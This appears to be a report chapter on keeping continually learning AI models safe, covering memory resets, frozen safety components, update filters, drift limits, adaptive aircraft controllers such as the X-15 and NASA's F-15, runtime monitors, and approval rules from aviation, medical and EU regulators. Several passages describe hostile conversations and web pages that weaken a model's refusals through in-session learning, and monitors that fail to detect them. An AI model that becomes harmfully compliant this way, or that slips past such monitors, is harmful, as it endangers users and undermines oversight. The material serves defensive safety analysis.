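Limits on learning might prevent some of the accidents that good records help with afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would keep a model within a measured distance of the version that testers examined. It also suggests mandatory logs of updates and an architecture that separates stable components, which hold safety behaviour, from plastic ones, which learn. It doesn't describe any of these as fully developed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose update rules that shrink differences between states, conditions on when a system may adapt, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning. Experiments have tested some parts of these proposals.

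#### Resets

Resetting the memory after every session stops changes from accumulating over months or reaching other users. It needs no detector, but it erases everything useful the model learned. A reset also offers no protection during the session, and 11 messages were enough to weaken refusals in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

Operators could reset the model more often and carry forward a short text summary that a person or another model has checked. The model would lose details with each reset, and summaries can leave out rules the user wanted it to follow.

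#### Fixed components

Freezing part of a model prevents updates from overwriting that part, but also prevents it from learning. For example, an assistant with fixed refusals at a hospital could not learn that the hospital's pharmacists have good reasons to ask about lethal doses.

Freezing the ordinary weights is not enough, because the session adapters that raised harmful compliance did not change those weights. A stronger separation would put the safety check in a second model that does not learn and whose memory the session cannot write to. That model could still block a dangerous answer after the first model had changed, but it would have to detect the danger without using anything learned in the session.

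#### Filters on what the model may learn

A filter keeps selected text from changing the model. Screening users' messages stopped every hostile conversation that Feng and colleagues tried, though none of those conversations were written to evade the screen. An operator can also filter by source, for example by letting an adapter learn from its user's messages but never from web pages. The adapter would then miss useful facts on those pages.

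A memory layer cannot skip a web page this way, because writing to the memory is part of how it processes text. The software could make a temporary copy of the model's state, let the copy read the page and report one fact, such as a price, then delete the copy, so that only the reported fact enters the main session. A hostile page could still affect the wording of that fact, but it could influence the main session much less through a short answer in a fixed format than through 50,000 tokens of text.

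#### Pauses and approval before use

Pausing updates when an alarm goes off prevents further changes but does not undo earlier ones. If the operator tests a model every 500 messages and waits for two failures in a row, nearly 1,000 harmful updates could happen before the pause. The operator then has to restore a snapshot from before the first failed test. Pausing also stops learning during every false alarm.

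Pausing updates helps only if the alarm that triggers the pause detects the attack. Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms worked in their tests of an intrusion detector, but the published perplexity detector failed to flag any of Feng and colleagues' 100 hostile chat sessions.

A system can instead hold back every update until it passes a test. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a design with a working version that learns and a committed version that answers users. Changes reach users only after passing a test on data that the model never trains on, and the operator can discard the working version or return to an earlier committed one. Changes that stay in the working version cannot affect users, but a harmful change that the test misses would reach them, so the paper goes too far in concluding that teaching can never degrade the model that users receive. Users also have to wait for improvements,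 which makes the design unsuitable for a memory that must use a sentence immediately after reading it.

#### Repeated safety training

Repeating some of the original safety training can make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests again. Unlike a rollback, this lets the model keep much of what it has learned, but it can weaken useful skills, and each repetition creates another version to test. In the results described earlier, a short course of safety training barely helped one self-trained model, while harmful prompts in test-time reinforcement learning often strengthened refusals but weakened reasoning. Safety training also does not remove the update that caused the problem, so the behaviour may return when learning resumes.

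### Why a size cap is not a behaviour cap

Limiting the size of updates prevents sudden large changes to the weights, but it also slows learning when a large change would be useful. The limit has to apply to the weights' total distance from the tested version, because if it applies only to each update, 1,000 updates of size 0.1 in the same direction add up to a change of 100.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, tested a softer limit in models that reconstruct moving scenes from video frames. After each batch of frames, the software pulls the fast weights part of the way back towards a set of reference values called anchors:

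new weight = updated weight - λF × (updated weight - anchor)

F estimates how important the weight is, and λ sets the overall strength of the pull. If the anchor is 1 and λF is 0.2, the pull reduces an updated weight of 1.5 to 1.4.

Pulling the fast weights toward the anchors improved the reconstructions. Models scored 26.9 decibels (higher is better) without the pull, 28.3 with anchors fixed at the starting weights, and 29.9 with anchors that slowly followed the fast weights. At least in this task, limiting weight changes can therefore improve a model's results as well as protect it.

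However, the version with the best image quality offers the least assurance, because its anchors follow the weights and a slow drift moves them too. Gradual attacks shifted what the older network detectors classified as normal traffic in the same way. Fixed anchors keep pulling the model towards the version that testers examined, but image quality was 1.6 decibels lower with them. Ma and colleagues measured image quality, so their results do not show whether either kind of anchor would preserve refusals.

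Even a strict limit on total distance does not limit behaviour to the same degree. Let M be the change to a memory matrix and q a query of length one. The norm of M is the most by which it can stretch any vector, so if the norm is 0.1, then

|Mq| ≤ 0.1 × |q| = 0.1

The layer's output moves by at most 0.1. Suppose a simplified model refuses a request if a score is below zero, and the score is -0.04. An increase of 0.1 brings the score to 0.06, and the model complies. Real models make many such close decisions. In Yuan and colleagues' example, rounding alone changed which word came first.

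Later layers can also enlarge the change. If they multiply it by 40, a change of 0.1 becomes 4, which is enough to turn a firm refusal with a score of -3 into compliance. Many models also rescale a layer's output to a standard length. Rescaling an output from length 0.2 to 1 can turn a change of 0.1 into about 0.5.

The same cap can have different effects on different models. In the earlier pair of two-weight models, adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output by 0.1 if the weights are (1, 1), but by 1 if they are (10, 0.1).

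A size cap would guarantee that some decisions stay the same if the developer also knew how much the later layers could enlarge a change. If they could enlarge it at most 40 times, a cap of 0.1 would ensure that no decision with a score more than 4 from the threshold could flip. But the possible enlargements multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers could double a change, the maximum enlargement would be 1,024 times, and the guarantee would cover only scores more than about 102 from the threshold. Control engineers can sometimes prove much tighter limits for machines that adjust themselves, because the equations that describe those machines are far simpler.

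## Adaptive controllers in aircraft and other machines

An autopilot compares an aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot asked for and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts. Engineers usually choose the gains before flight, but a given movement of the tail has far more effect in dense air than at the edge of space, and damage can suddenly change that effect. An adaptive controller adjusts its gains during the flight, so its gains in an emergency differ from the ones engineers tested on the ground.

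Engineers can sometimes prove that an adaptive controller will stay stable while its gains change, without predicting what the gains will be. They define a quantity that combines the current error with the distance between the current and ideal gains, then show that the controller's adjustments can never increase it.

### A stability proof with one gain

Let x be the aircraft's pitch rate, which is how fast its nose is rising. Control engineers call the machine under control the plant, and the simplest plant is

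x' = ax + u

Here x' is the rate at which x changes and u is the control input. The constant a is unknown. If it is positive, any disturbance grows unless the controller acts. The engineers describe the motion they want with a reference model, in which x_m moves smoothly towards the pilot's command r:

x_m' = -x_m + r

The controller applies u = -kx + r, where k is its gain. If the engineers knew a, they could set k to k* = a + 1, and the aircraft would behave exactly like the reference model. Because they don't, the controller starts with a guess and corrects it using the tracking error, e = x - x_m:

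k' = g e x

The constant g sets the speed of learning. The size of each change depends on an error multiplied by an input, as in a delta-rule memory.

Combining these equations gives e' = -e - (k - k*)x. Now define

V = e²/2 + (k - k*)²/(2g)

V is zero only when the error is zero and the gain is ideal. Its rate of change is

V' = e e' + (k - k*)k'/g = -e² - (k - k*)ex + (k - k*)ex = -e²

The two terms that contain the unknown k* cancel, which leaves V falling at a rate of e², so V never increases. The error therefore never exceeds √(2V(0)), where V(0) is the starting value, and the gain stays within √(2gV(0)) of k*. If the pilot's command also stays within limits, the error can't change arbitrarily fast, so each return to a sizeable error would lower V by at least a fixed amount. V can't fall below zero, so these returns must eventually stop and the error tends to zero.

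The proof does not show that k reaches k*. Suppose a = 1, so that k* = 2, and let g = 3. The pilot commands r = 0, the reference model is at rest, and the aircraft starts at x = 1 with k = 0. V(0) is about 1.17, so the error can never exceed 1.53. The error rises to about 1.15 and then falls to zero, while k settles at 3. The controller stops adjusting k because no error remains. If the pilot held a nonzero command, k would approach 2, because a wrong gain would keep producing an error.

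The guarantee is also useful only if the bound is below the error at which the aircraft breaks up. A bound of 1.53, for example, does not rule out a breakup at an error of 1.4. Because V(0) depends on k*, engineers can calculate the bound only if they know a range for a.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the equation for the plant is complete, that *a* stays constant, that the sensor is exact and that the control acts immediately. Real aircraft bend, and their actuators (the motors that move the control surfaces) take time to respond. Engineers call effects missing from the equations "unmodelled dynamics".

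*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that dynamics omitted from the model could destabilize the adaptive controllers of the time. The error equations contained two "infinite-gain operators", parts of the system in which a limited input can produce an unlimited output. Sinusoidal commands at certain frequencies, or disturbances in the measured output, could drive up the controller's gain until the system became unstable. A related thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, examined a wide class of designs, including self-tuning controllers and versions that work in discrete time steps.

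The one-gain controller shows how this happens. Suppose a = 1, g = 3 and r = 0 as before, the gain k starts at its ideal value of 2, and the sensor reads 0.1 too high. The controller then sets a slightly wrong input, and the measured error settles near -0.1/(k - 1), which never reaches zero. Since k' is 3 times the square of this error, k keeps rising. It reaches about 5.5 after 1,000 seconds and would reach 22 after 100,000. The measured error shrinks as k rises, so an engineer who watched only the error would think the controller was improving.

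A high gain does no harm in the simplified plant. But if the control signal passes through two components that each respond with a lag of a tenth of a second, the system is unstable at any gain above 16.2. The drifting gain crosses that limit after about 39,000 seconds (11 hours) of apparently excellent control, and the aircraft begins to oscillate.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a journal version, which appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and an editor's note that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years. According to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers developed modifications to counteract such instabilities, and aerospace engineers later became interested in adaptive control again.

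A dead zone stops learning while the error is small. With a dead zone of 0.05, the gain in the example stops changing at 3 because the measured error has fallen to 0.05. However, the controller never corrects errors smaller than that, and the engineers have to know roughly how large the sensor error can be.

Leakage continually pulls the gain back towards a chosen value, often zero:

k' = g e x - s k

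With s = 0.01, the gain settles at about 2.2. The gate in a gated delta memory and the forgetting term in Titans work similarly to this leakage. But leakage also removes gain that the controller needs. In smooth flight with an accurate sensor, no error sustains the gain, so it leaks from 2 to 1 in about 69 seconds. The aircraft becomes unstable again once the gain falls below 1, and the next gust produces a growing error until the controller relearns its gain.

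Projection keeps the gain inside a fixed range, for example between 0 and 10. The drift then stops at 10, well below the unstable region. This works only if engineers know a range that contains the ideal gain and excludes the dangerous ones. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, prove that a smooth form of projection can keep a controller robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof relies on the system behaving like an ordinary linear one while the gain is at the edge of its range. It covers linear plants that do not change with time and whose states sensors can measure.

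### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The method needed no accurate model of the aircraft, but it had no stability proof of the kind described above.

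The system flew 65 times, to a maximum altitude of 354,200 feet. On re-entry it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, and NASA judged it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. But the gain depended on the oscillation signal, and other signals could interfere. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements could push the gain too low. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, which made the gain rise too far. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

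On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the accident.

One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc in the thin air, and for almost three minutes it disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on, and some of the data reaching the ground became erratic. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Ground controllers had signs of trouble but kept telling him he looked "real good". He changed to manual control of the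 small rockets that steer the aircraft at high altitude, and evidence suggests he forgot to disengage the adaptive system. The aircraft went into a spin.

Adams came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

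The adaptive system's oscillations therefore produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but the system did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues say the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and the immediate cause was the failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot. Three of their eight contributing factors involve the adaptive system: its known tendency to oscillate at high gain, a design that let its failure interfere with the pilot's control, and Adams's apparent failure to disengage it. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

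*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) simulates the aircraft with the original controller and proposes a "provably correct" replacement. Such a controller might have avoided the final oscillations, but a stability proof would not have stopped the motor from arcing or made the instrument clearer. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines the electrical, control and instrument failures together because they affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

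NASA (2015) reports that engineers explained the oscillation with describing function analysis, a decades-old method that approximates a nonlinear component by its response to a sine wave. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the problem. The analysis gives the conditions under which oscillation occurs, whether or not anyone has chosen to simulate them.

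### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned in flight. The networks changed the control commands directly in response to tracking errors, without first identifying the cause. In the first phase of the project, described in *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System*, a network determined how the aircraft responded to its controls, and a separate algorithm used this information to calculate the controller's gains.

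These networks were much simpler than the name suggests. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes three, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. The pitch network multiplied its inputs by seven weights and added the results. The software updated the weights 80 times a second, using the error multiplied by the input, with a leakage term that grew with the error. It also kept the weights within fixed limits and had dead zones, which the engineers set at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres with no failure.

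To test the system, NASA simulated damage to the aircraft's canards, small forward wings that normally moved with the angle of the airflow to keep the aircraft stable. NASA did this by changing a multiplier in the canards' control software, which made the aircraft progressively less stable. The table shows two margins that Bosworth measured. The gain margin is how far the overall gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag it could tolerate.

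| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, learning off | Gain margin, learning on | Phase margin, learning off | Phase margin, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| -1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| -1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| -1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |

In the worst case tested both with and without learning, the gain could fall by 18% before instability with learning off and by 44% with it on. The phase margin also improved, but the tolerable extra delay rose proportionally less, from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, because the adapted system also reacted faster.

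When the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre without resetting the weights, they kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against high-frequency oscillation shrank. The learning rule reduced the tracking error but had no measurement of the stability margin, so it could reduce the error while making the aircraft less stable. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, a follow-up report by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, adds that the original system gave little or no improvement when NASA simulated failed control surfaces, and that it was prone to oscillations in which the pilot's corrections made the motion worse.

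#### How NASA kept the flights safe

The learning software ran on a single experimental computer, while the basic flight controls ran on four redundant channels. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a safety monitor between the two, called a floating limiter. Any network command beyond the monitor's fixed outer limits switched the research system off immediately. A narrower window inside these limits moved slowly to centre itself on the network's command. Commands within the window passed freely. If a command moved too fast, the monitor held it to the speed of the window's edge, and if it stayed at the edge too long, the monitor switched the research system off.

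The floating limiter let the network make the large, slow corrections that a damaged aircraft needs, as well as small, fast ones, but blocked large, fast ones. It applies to the network's output instead of its weights, and it restricts a combination of size and speed, whereas many of the limits on language model updates described earlier restrict only the size of a change.

The pilots had three ways to disengage the system. They flew each simulated failure with learning off before flying it with learning on, and increased its severity in steps. The control room gave permission before each switch selection and then checked the result on its own instruments. The pilots flew only manoeuvres predicted to load the structure to at most 70% of its design limit.

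### What a certificate would have to cover

These were research flights, with test pilots and a control room full of engineers. Certifying a learning controller for ordinary use would require evidence of how it behaves in conditions that nobody has flown and with weights it has not yet reached. According to a NASA fact sheet, one aim of the programme was to prove a process for testing such networks, as well as the networks' performance.

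The team tested a small subset of the roughly 450 combinations of settings that the cockpit software allowed, and each combination could lead to countless different weights. Stability margins, a standard measure of a fixed controller's safety, strictly apply only to a system that doesn't change. Bosworth therefore calculated them with the weights fixed at their average value from each test. He found this approximation reasonable, but it describes the controller with fixed weights, not how it learns.

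The team also needed evidence that the monitors worked. They wanted to run a model of structural loads on board as a safety check, but the model was too large for the flight computer. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway.

Engineers can cover unseen weights by proving that the controller is stable for every permitted weight. In the one-gain example with two lags, suppose they know only that a lies between -1 and 1. Any fixed gain from 2 to 10 is then stable for every possible a, and projection can keep the gain in that range. But a system that is stable at each fixed gain can still become unstable if the gain changes quickly, because switching between two stable behaviours at the wrong moments can add energy. Engineers therefore also need a limit on the speed of learning, or one function like V that decreases for all the permitted gains.

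The number of weights also limits testing. Trying ten values for each of the seven weights in the F-15's pitch network produces 10 million combinations, which a computer can check for a simple aircraft model. A similar search is impossible for the largest Qwen3.5 model, which has about 47 million rewritable numbers.

NASA's next adaptive controller, for the Space Launch System rocket, was simpler. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and the adaptive part raises the total gain when the tracking error is too large and lowers it when it detects undesirable frequencies (NASA, 2015). The engineers chose this design because it was predictable and directly related to classical stability margins. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 fighter over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight. The simpler design can learn less than the F-15's networks, but it leaves far fewer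 possible behaviours to check.

### A verified controller in reserve

Runtime assurance reduces the need to verify the learning controller. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and if the aircraft comes too close to a limit, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. The learning controller can then be arbitrarily complex, provided the monitor and the backup are reliable.

The difficult part is choosing when to switch to the backup. Suppose an aircraft follows x' = x + u, where the control input u must lie between -12 and 12, and is safe while x is between -10 and 10. At x = 10, the backup can apply u = -12, which makes x fall at a rate of 2. Beyond x = 12, no permitted input can bring x back.

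The monitor must act before x reaches 10, because the learning controller might push in the wrong direction at full strength until the next check. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to switch once x passes about 7.9. If it checks every half second, it has to switch at about 1.3, which would leave the learning controller only a small range to operate in. With one check per second, no threshold is safe, because x could go from 0 to about 20 between checks.

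These calculations need at least a worst-case model of the plant, an accurate measurement of x, an agreed safe range, and a backup that works from every state in which it might take over. The last requirement is hard to meet for damaged aircraft. An adaptive controller is most useful after a failure nobody planned for, but engineers may have verified the backup only for the undamaged aircraft. On the F-15, the ordinary controller had a gain margin of only 0.6 dB at the most severe canard setting, so switching learning off there would have left the aircraft barely stable.

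The X-15 accident adds the practical condition that the adaptive part must be disconnected when the backup takes over. Adams switched to manual control, but the adaptive system remained connected and could still move the control surfaces.

### What carries over to language models

A memory layer has something very like the stability proof. Suppose one fixed matrix S* would return the right value for every key the memory receives. If keys have length one and the gate stays at one, each write of strength b lowers the squared distance between the memory S and S* by

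b(2 - b) |S k - v|²

So the distance cannot grow while b is between 0 and 1, just as V cannot grow in the controller. Language models have an advantage here, because developers know the update rule exactly, while engineers have to estimate how an aircraft responds.

Text does not have to fit any fixed matrix S*. If a user schedules a meeting for Monday and later moves it to Tuesday, the same key may need two different values, which no single matrix can return. The controller's proof has a similar weakness when the value of *a* changes, but an aircraft's physics limits how *a* can change, while a hostile user can choose the text that does the most damage.

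An aircraft's tracking error measures something the pilot cares about, so reducing it usually improves the flight, whereas a memory layer's error measures how well the layer predicts stored values. When a model reads a page of harmful instructions, an error of zero means the memory has recorded them perfectly. Developers have no continuous measure of whether an assistant is becoming less honest or more willing to help an attacker. They can estimate this with test questions, but the update rule does not use the results, much as the F-15's networks did not use the stability margin.

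Developers also lack an equation for the plant, which for an assistant would include the user, the websites it reads and the software it operates. Nobody can write down how these will respond to the assistant's next answer, so a developer can prove that the memory stays within limits but not that the conversation does.

Runtime assurance depends on a safe range, and there is no agreed safe range for text. A limit on pitch rate applies to every flight, whereas the same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. A developer can train a classifier to mark the boundary, but it will misclassify some answers, and people will disagree about others. Text can also become dangerous suddenly, for example in the fourth paragraph of an answer after three harmless ones, so a monitor that relies on a gradual approach to the boundary may give no warning.

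An aircraft keeps moving while its monitor calculates, but software can hold back a language model's finished answer until a separate system has checked it. This is a large advantage because the monitor only has to evaluate that answer, rather than predict what the model will do next. However, an agent can't take back an email it has already sent or a file deletion it has already made.

A suitable backup is harder to find. One option is the same model with its updates removed, which is the version the developer tested. But in Feng and colleagues' hostile conversations, frozen models also gave harmful answers, and removing the adapter did not remove its effect on the conversation. A fixed refusal message is the only backup whose output the developer knows completely in advance. It suits a chatbot that has just received a dangerous question, but it works less well for an agent halfway through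 moving a company's files, because stopping there can also do damage.

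## Approval rules for systems that change after release

NASA's learning controllers flew on research aircraft while staff in a control room monitored every flight. A product for ordinary use usually needs broader approval. If the product will keep changing, the regulator has to decide whether to approve one version, a range of permitted changes, or the process that makes the changes.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. If the regulator approves a single version, hospitals use exactly the version that was tested, but every improvement needs another approval. If the regulator approves a range of settings, the company might be free to set the score at which the software reports a fracture anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, provided it has shown that the whole range is safe. If the regulator approves a process, the company can retrain the software and release any version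 that passes agreed tests, so patients' safety depends heavily on how good those tests are.

### Aviation approves fixed versions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. It draws this distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, according to an FAA presentation (2024).

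A company can record data in flight and use it to train a better version of a learned AI system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the company can update. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI, because they require any system to do its intended job and keep the risk from failures acceptable, whatever technology it uses. The agency still wants new methods for showing that learned AI meets these rules, since nobody can trace a network's weights back to written requirements.

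When an AI system keeps learning in service, nobody can qualify each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. The FAA's roadmap treats this as a research topic and suggests that these systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. The roadmap doesn't ban learning in service, but it provides no way to get such a system approved.

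The FAA also insists that people treat AI as an algorithm, not a colleague. The designer and maintainer stay accountable for the system unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. By that principle, a company could not blame its software for what the software had learned from pilots.

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, in which a model continues to learn in operation. EASA also examines how a developer trains a model, which it calls "learning assurance", but only for training that ends before approval.

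Aviation rules limit even models whose weights are frozen. Engineers give each aircraft component an assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures down to E for failures with no effect on safety. On aircraft, EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples at level C or below only, and models trained on unlabelled data at level D only. These initial limits therefore exclude a neural network whose failure could destroy an aircraft, whether or not it learns in flight.

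In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on rules and logic) and operations in which the human user may be absent. The announcement doesn't mention learning in service. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean that the new issue covers it, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before release.

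These concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard that companies could use to show that a machine learning system is safe. Their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft, which covers only "non-adaptive" models trained on labelled examples. The committee presents the exclusion of online learning as a way to limit risk. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that keeps learning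 after deployment could be correct at first and later learn something harmful, so its original classification might no longer apply.

For aircraft, the draft standard has the same limit as EASA, level C. But for air traffic control software, it goes up to software assurance level 2, which EASA's concept paper initially excludes. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have a system that EASA would not yet accept.

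The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The committee plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

Companies may get their first experience with systems that learn in service from less critical uses. The FAA recommends starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. It also describes maintenance software that compares a real part with a digital model of it and may improve if it can learn over time. An engineer can check its warnings before anyone acts on them, which is rarely possible in the last seconds of a landing.

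### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a company makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new submission.

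The FDA's guidance of December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, divides a plan into three parts. For the fracture software, they might look like this:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The company intends to retrain the software on images from two new types of scanner.
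- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. The new version must find at least 92% of the fractures in 2,000 images that the company has never used for training.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The software may miss fewer fractures on the new scanners but raise more false alarms on the old ones.

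If the retrained software finds only 90% of the fractures, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new submission, because that changes what the device is for.

If a protocol allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates could take the detection rate from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this, for the same reason that fixed anchors resist slow drift better than moving ones.

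An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and wrote a regulation for devices of its type. The regulation requires a protocol for future changes that sets out the measures, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis for testing them. It also requires the company to work out how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. These requirements work much better for new versions of the software, which the company can test one at a time, than for software that changes during each scan.

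Besides new versions, the 2024 guidance allows for updates that software makes automatically and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients, so a plan could in principle cover continuous or per-patient learning. This doesn't show that the FDA has authorised such a plan. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically had "locked" algorithms.

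A plan for per-patient learning would also need a different test, because no company can try each patient's version on 2,000 images before using it. The company would have to test the update rule in advance on many recorded or simulated patients, then show that real patients resemble them.

Some insulin systems already adapt to each patient without relying on a plan for future versions. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the user's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to that person. The FDA cleared this adjustment as part of the design, so a change in one user's doses is normal operation. This is a precedent for approving an update rule. But the iLet receives frequent glucose readings, which show fairly directly whether its doses are working, and language models have no comparable measure of safety.

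### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets those requirements. The provider carries out the check itself for many uses but must involve an independent body for others.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

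Article 15 deals with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If the recruitment software ranks graduates of one university slightly too high, employers may interview and hire more of them, and training on those hires then reinforces the ranking. The provider must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs in this way, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

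The Act also defines when a changed system needs a new assessment. Under Article 3, a change after release is a "substantial modification" in either of two cases:

- the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it affects whether the system meets the requirements
- it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed

Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to include the technical measures that keep the system compliant.

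The provider of the recruitment software might document that it updates the weights every month using employers' ratings, that accuracy will stay above 90%, and that the software will reject any update that breaches this limit. An update that leaves accuracy at 93% would then need no new assessment. The software would need a new assessment if the provider adapted it to choose which employees to dismiss, because its purpose would have changed.

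The Act doesn't define how precisely a provider must describe later changes. Publishing only the update rule seems insufficient, because the exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", and no one can tell from the rule alone how performance will change. A provider could argue that the rule is enough because the rule and the inputs together determine every later change, but it would have a much stronger case if it also gave limits and evidence that the system stays within them.

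It is unclear how much of this will apply to aviation. EASA presents its proposed rules as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains the rule on feedback loops, but the exception for planned changes is elsewhere in the Act.

### What AI developers promise

Developers of large language models have also written their own rules on when to retest a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, if those changes meant that the model's earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. The examples were enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Enabling weight updates during inference would probably have counted, since it resembles enabling fine-tuning. The later updates in each user's session probably would not have counted, because all the examples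 are decisions by the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Neither of the 2025 documents listed weight updates during use as a trigger, so they left open whether and how often a model that learned from its users would need new tests.

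Rules based on computation are a poor fit for such updates. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If training a model of 100 billion parameters took 10^25 operations, a gradient step on a 1,000-token message would take about 6 × 10^14 operations, and the company would have to train on more than five billion messages to reach the threshold. But 11 messages were enough to weaken refusals in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

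The table compares the rules. The entries for developers describe the 2025 versions.

| Rules | What is fixed | What may change | Who checks | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Each version in service | New versions; learning in service is left to research | The designer supplies evidence to the FAA | Each new version |
| EASA Issue 02 and the SAE International and EUROCAE draft | The model at approval or deployment | Nothing through learning in service | The applicant and the aviation authority | By implication, any retrained model |
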